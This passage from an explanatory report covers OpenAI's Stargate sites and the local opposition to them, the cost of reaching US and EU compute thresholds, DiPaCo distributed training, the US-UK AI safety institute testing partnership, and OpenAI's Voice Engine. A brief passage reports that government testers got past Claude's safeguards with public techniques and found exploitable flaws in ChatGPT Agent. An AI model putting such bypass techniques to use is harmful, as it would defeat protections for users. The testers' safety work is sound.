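Besides Port Washington, OpenAI has Stargate sites under way in Milam County, Texas; Saline Township, Michigan; and Lordstown, Ohio. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected these four sites, together with those in Abilene, Shackelford County and New Mexico, to exceed 9 GW in total by 2029. Epoch AI made that forecast before OpenAI announced the Georgia site or leased the 10 GW campus.

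### Local opposition

In a November 2025 survey cited by Pendleton and Schuessler, 78% of American adults were somewhat or very concerned that data centers would raise their electricity bills. The large AI companies signed a White House pledge in March 2026 to pay for the power and grid upgrades they need, but the pledge has no enforcement mechanism. OpenAI made a similar promise to Georgia customers when it announced its project there with the utility Georgia Power, according to WSB-TV's *OpenAI plans massive data center facility in Georgia* (2026).

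The promise left many people in Effingham County unsatisfied. County officials had kept the project secret for months, and existing zoning rules did not require a public review. *Georgia Residents Sue Over OpenAI Data Center* (Krugman, 2026) reports that residents and environmental advocates sued in September over the lack of public input, the environmental effects and electricity costs. By mid-November, opponents had filed three lawsuits, one alleging conspiracy and racketeering.

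On 17 November, the county commissioners approved the site plan in front of a jeering crowd and postponed a vote on a moratorium until January. The moratorium would apply only to future projects. OpenAI has agreed to pay for free school lunches and has extended an earth bank to reduce noise. One commissioner said he often hears from residents who support the project. Elsewhere on the Georgia coast, local governments responded to OpenAI's announcement by passing moratoriums.

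In September, New Mexico's Supreme Court unanimously rejected an environmental group's challenge and allowed Project Jupiter's air-permit process to resume, according to Salas's *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (2026). Six weeks later, Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) reported that neither the state's environment department nor the hearing officer would officially decide on the timetable. On 19 November, the Center for Biological Diversity sued the state for approving hundreds of millions of gallons of water for construction. Its *Lawsuit Challenges New Mexico’s OK of Water for Project Jupiter Construction* (2026) argues that the state should first have notified the public and held a hearing.

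Lordstown has banned future data centers, and the Michigan site has also met local opposition. In Texas, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned on pausing all data center permits until the state has new safeguards. She takes office on 19 January 2027 but says she cannot stop projects that already have permits, so OpenAI benefits from VoltaGrid having received its approval in November.

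## What else happened that week, and how has it held up?

By early 2024, the US government and the EU had begun to regulate AI models using compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the EU's AI Act set one at 10^25. In the newsletter that covered Stargate, Clark also estimated the cost of reaching each threshold.

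### What the thresholds meant in dollars

The US order required developers to tell the government about any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and to show how they had tested it. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

The EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced and therefore poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than expected for its compute. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from when the model passed the threshold.

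Clark assumed that each H100 would perform 8×10^14 useful operations a second, the speed used above for a 5 GW machine, and that renting one cost $2 an hour:

8×10^14 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds = 2.88×10^18 FLOP per chip-hour

10^26 FLOP ÷ 2.88×10^18 FLOP per chip-hour ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours

34.7 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $69 million

The EU threshold is a tenth as high, so reaching it would cost about $7 million. Clark then multiplied both figures by 1.5 to allow for bugs and breakdowns, which gave about $104 million and $10 million. On Nvidia's older A100 chips, 10^26 FLOP would cost $119 million without that allowance. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks.

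The European Commission puts the cost of a 10^25 run higher, at tens of millions of euros. Clark's figure is low partly because he assumed 8-bit arithmetic, and using slower 16-bit arithmetic would double the cost. He also counted only chip rental, not staff or the experiments that precede a large run.

### Did the EU rule catch more companies than expected?

Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but that many had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies and models than it had expected when it drafted the law. He guessed that Mistral, a French company, had already passed the threshold with its Mistral Large model.

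The guess was probably right. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large took 1.1×10^25 FLOP to train, but this is a rough figure based on the cost of training, and a small error could put the model below the threshold.

The wider prediction has held up better for models than for companies. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed were above 10^25 FLOP, and it could not rule out that another 22 were too. Only 12 developers had made the 33 models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a voluntary code for complying with the law, had assumed that the rules would cover about five to 15 companies. Twelve is within that range, though the number covered may be lower because some of the developers may not offer their models in the EU.

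The threshold may not stay at 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above that level by the end of 2028. In July 2025, the experts who drafted the code warned that the threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models. They urged the Commission to raise it, give developers a quick way to contest it, or add criteria based on what a model can do.

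Raising the threshold would only help for a while, because more and more models will exceed it unless regulators keep raising it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its 2027 projections range from about 10 models in the conservative scenario to about 80 in the aggressive one.

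### Which rules apply now

The US threshold did not last long enough to matter much. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok-3, came out the following month. California has since used the same threshold in a law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to publish their safety plans, and developers must report serious incidents to the state.

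A national threshold is still disputed. After Amodei called for federal AI safety legislation in November 2026, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks criticised a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said leading models now use about 10^27, a hundred times as much, and that the rule could burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. At Clark's 2024 prices, a 10^27 run would cost about $700 million, or $1 billion with his allowance for problems, so Sacks is right that the cutoff would reach companies far smaller than the leading ones.

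The EU's rules are in force, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts behind the code had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

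### DiPaCo and training on scattered machines

Clark's newsletter also covered DiPaCo (Distributed Path Composition), the Google method that he thought could undermine compute rules. *DiPaCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method trains a model on small, poorly connected groups of chips that exchange results only occasionally.

DiPaCo splits the network into levels, each with several alternative modules. Choosing one module from each level produces a path, which works as a small language model of its own. The main test used two levels of 16 modules each, giving 16 × 16 = 256 paths.

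Before the main training begins, a program called a router assigns each document to a suitable path based on its first 32 tokens. In the largest test, it chose the best two paths for each document, which sorted the documents into 256 overlapping sets, one for each path. Each group of chips then trains its own path on that path's documents without communicating with the other groups.

Paths share modules, however, so the groups gradually produce different versions of the same module. Every few hundred steps, the system averages the changes that the groups have made to each module, uses the result to update the shared copy and sends the new copy back to them. This synchronisation method comes from DiLoCo, an earlier Google method. No location has to hold the whole network, and answering a question takes only one path at a time.

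Each path had 150 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers measured the perplexity of the network and of an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. DiPaCo scored 11.38, against 11.41 for the ordinary model, and trained in 45% less time.

DiPaCo reached that score by choosing a new path every 64 tokens during the test. With one path per document, its perplexity was 12.39, or 12.22 if the researchers stopped training each path at its best point. DiPaCo also needed more than ten times as much chip time as the ordinary model, even though its training took less time. Each of its 256 groups had an eighth as many chips as the ordinary model, so running them all at once would take 32 times as many chips.

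The more encouraging result was that the groups lost little by communicating rarely. In a version with 64 paths, synchronising at every step improved perplexity by only 0.1 and required hundreds of times as much communication. In two smaller versions, synchronising rarely gave slightly better results.

### Would this undermine compute rules?

Clark thought Google would have to develop such techniques if it wanted to train models too large for any one site, even though they would weaken rules built around a few big data centers. His argument is strongest against rules that apply to individual data centers. Biden's order also required companies to report large computing clusters, but it defined a cluster as machines in a single data center, so a company could have avoided the rule by using many smaller sites. The thresholds for models instead count all the compute in a training run, wherever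 the chips are. A developer using DiPaCo would reach them sooner than one using an ordinary method, since DiPaCo needs more compute for the same result. Scattered training does make it harder to catch a developer that fails to report its model.

The test was too small to show whether DiPaCo would work for leading models. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has about 300 times as many parameters as the ordinary model in the comparison. Douillard and colleagues tried only one path size and one dataset, and did not study how performance changes with scale. They acknowledged that DiPaCo was much less efficient than a standard model designed to make the best use of its compute.

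Later work has made more progress with DiLoCo than with DiPaCo's system of paths. *Towards a Distributed Free Lunch* (2025) describes training models with billions of parameters to similar quality with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The method sends only part of the model at a time, compresses the data and lets chips keep working during the exchange. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* found that DiLoCo improves predictably with model size and can beat ordinary training that splits the data among chips.

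The startup Prime Intellect has also tried DiLoCo outside a single company's network. *INTELLECT-1 Release* describes a 10-billion-parameter model trained on machines around the world, whereas the largest model in the original DiLoCo experiments had 400 million parameters. Prime Intellect used about one trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 6×10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold.

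These results make Clark's concern more realistic than it was in 2024, but a developer still has to get the chips. He calculated that reaching 10^26 FLOP would take 10,000 H100s almost five months. Spreading the chips over 20 sites would make them harder to spot from a satellite, but the companies that sold or rented them out would still have records.

### The US-UK testing agreement

Clark also pointed out that governments would need people who could interpret test results for the models above their thresholds. Britain and the US had each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to do this kind of work, and on 1 April 2024 they agreed that the institutes would work together.

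According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the UK and US AI safety institutes planned to develop a shared approach to testing models and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also planned to work together on research, share information and consider exchanging staff. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* described the agreement as following through on commitments made at the AI Safety Summit in Britain the previous November. The agreement gave neither institute the power to demand access to a model, so both depended on the companies' cooperation.

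The institutes soon did more than they had promised. In November 2024 they published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published another, of OpenAI's o1. They had tested both models before release. Both evaluations covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, including AI research. The institutes also tested Claude's safeguards against harmful requests, and the US institute got around them in most cases with publicly known techniques.

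Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June and focused it more on standards and competitiveness. Both kept testing, and in September 2025 OpenAI credited the US center with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws with other weaknesses to take control of the computer the agent was using.

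The experts behind the European Commission's code cited the British institute as an example of how to hire. It had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching people directly, paying unusually high salaries for government and deciding quickly, even though it had no regulation to enforce. The EU has legal powers that the British institute lacks, but too few experts to use them fully.

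### Voice Engine

On 29 March 2024, the day of the Stargate article, OpenAI previewed a model called Voice Engine that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) says OpenAI developed the model in late 2022 and was already using it for ChatGPT's preset voices. The company had been testing custom voices with a small group of partners since late 2023.

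Some of the uses were clearly valuable. Doctors at a Rhode Island hospital group recreated the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. Other partners used the model to translate videos while keeping the speaker's voice, or to give distinctive voices to people who cannot speak.

OpenAI decided not to release Voice Engine widely because of the risk of impersonation, particularly in an election year. In January 2024, a political consultant had used a fake Biden voice in automated calls urging people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. The US Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in such calls illegal the next month, as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes. OpenAI had been showing the technology to senior policymakers since the summer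 of 2023, according to its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*.

OpenAI required its partners to get explicit consent from anyone whose voice they copied and to tell listeners that the voice was artificial. The partners could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio to trace where a recording came from. For any wider release, it recommended checking that speakers had knowingly added their voices and blocking voices too similar to those of prominent people. It also urged banks to stop using voices to verify customers.

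A year later, OpenAI had still not released Voice Engine to the public. Its caution did not keep voice cloning off the market, because other companies were already selling it. Consumer Reports examined six voice cloning products in March 2025 and found that four had no meaningful technical safeguards against copying someone's voice without consent.

In June 2025, someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted at least three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The next month, Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity. OpenAI had advised them to stop more than a year earlier.
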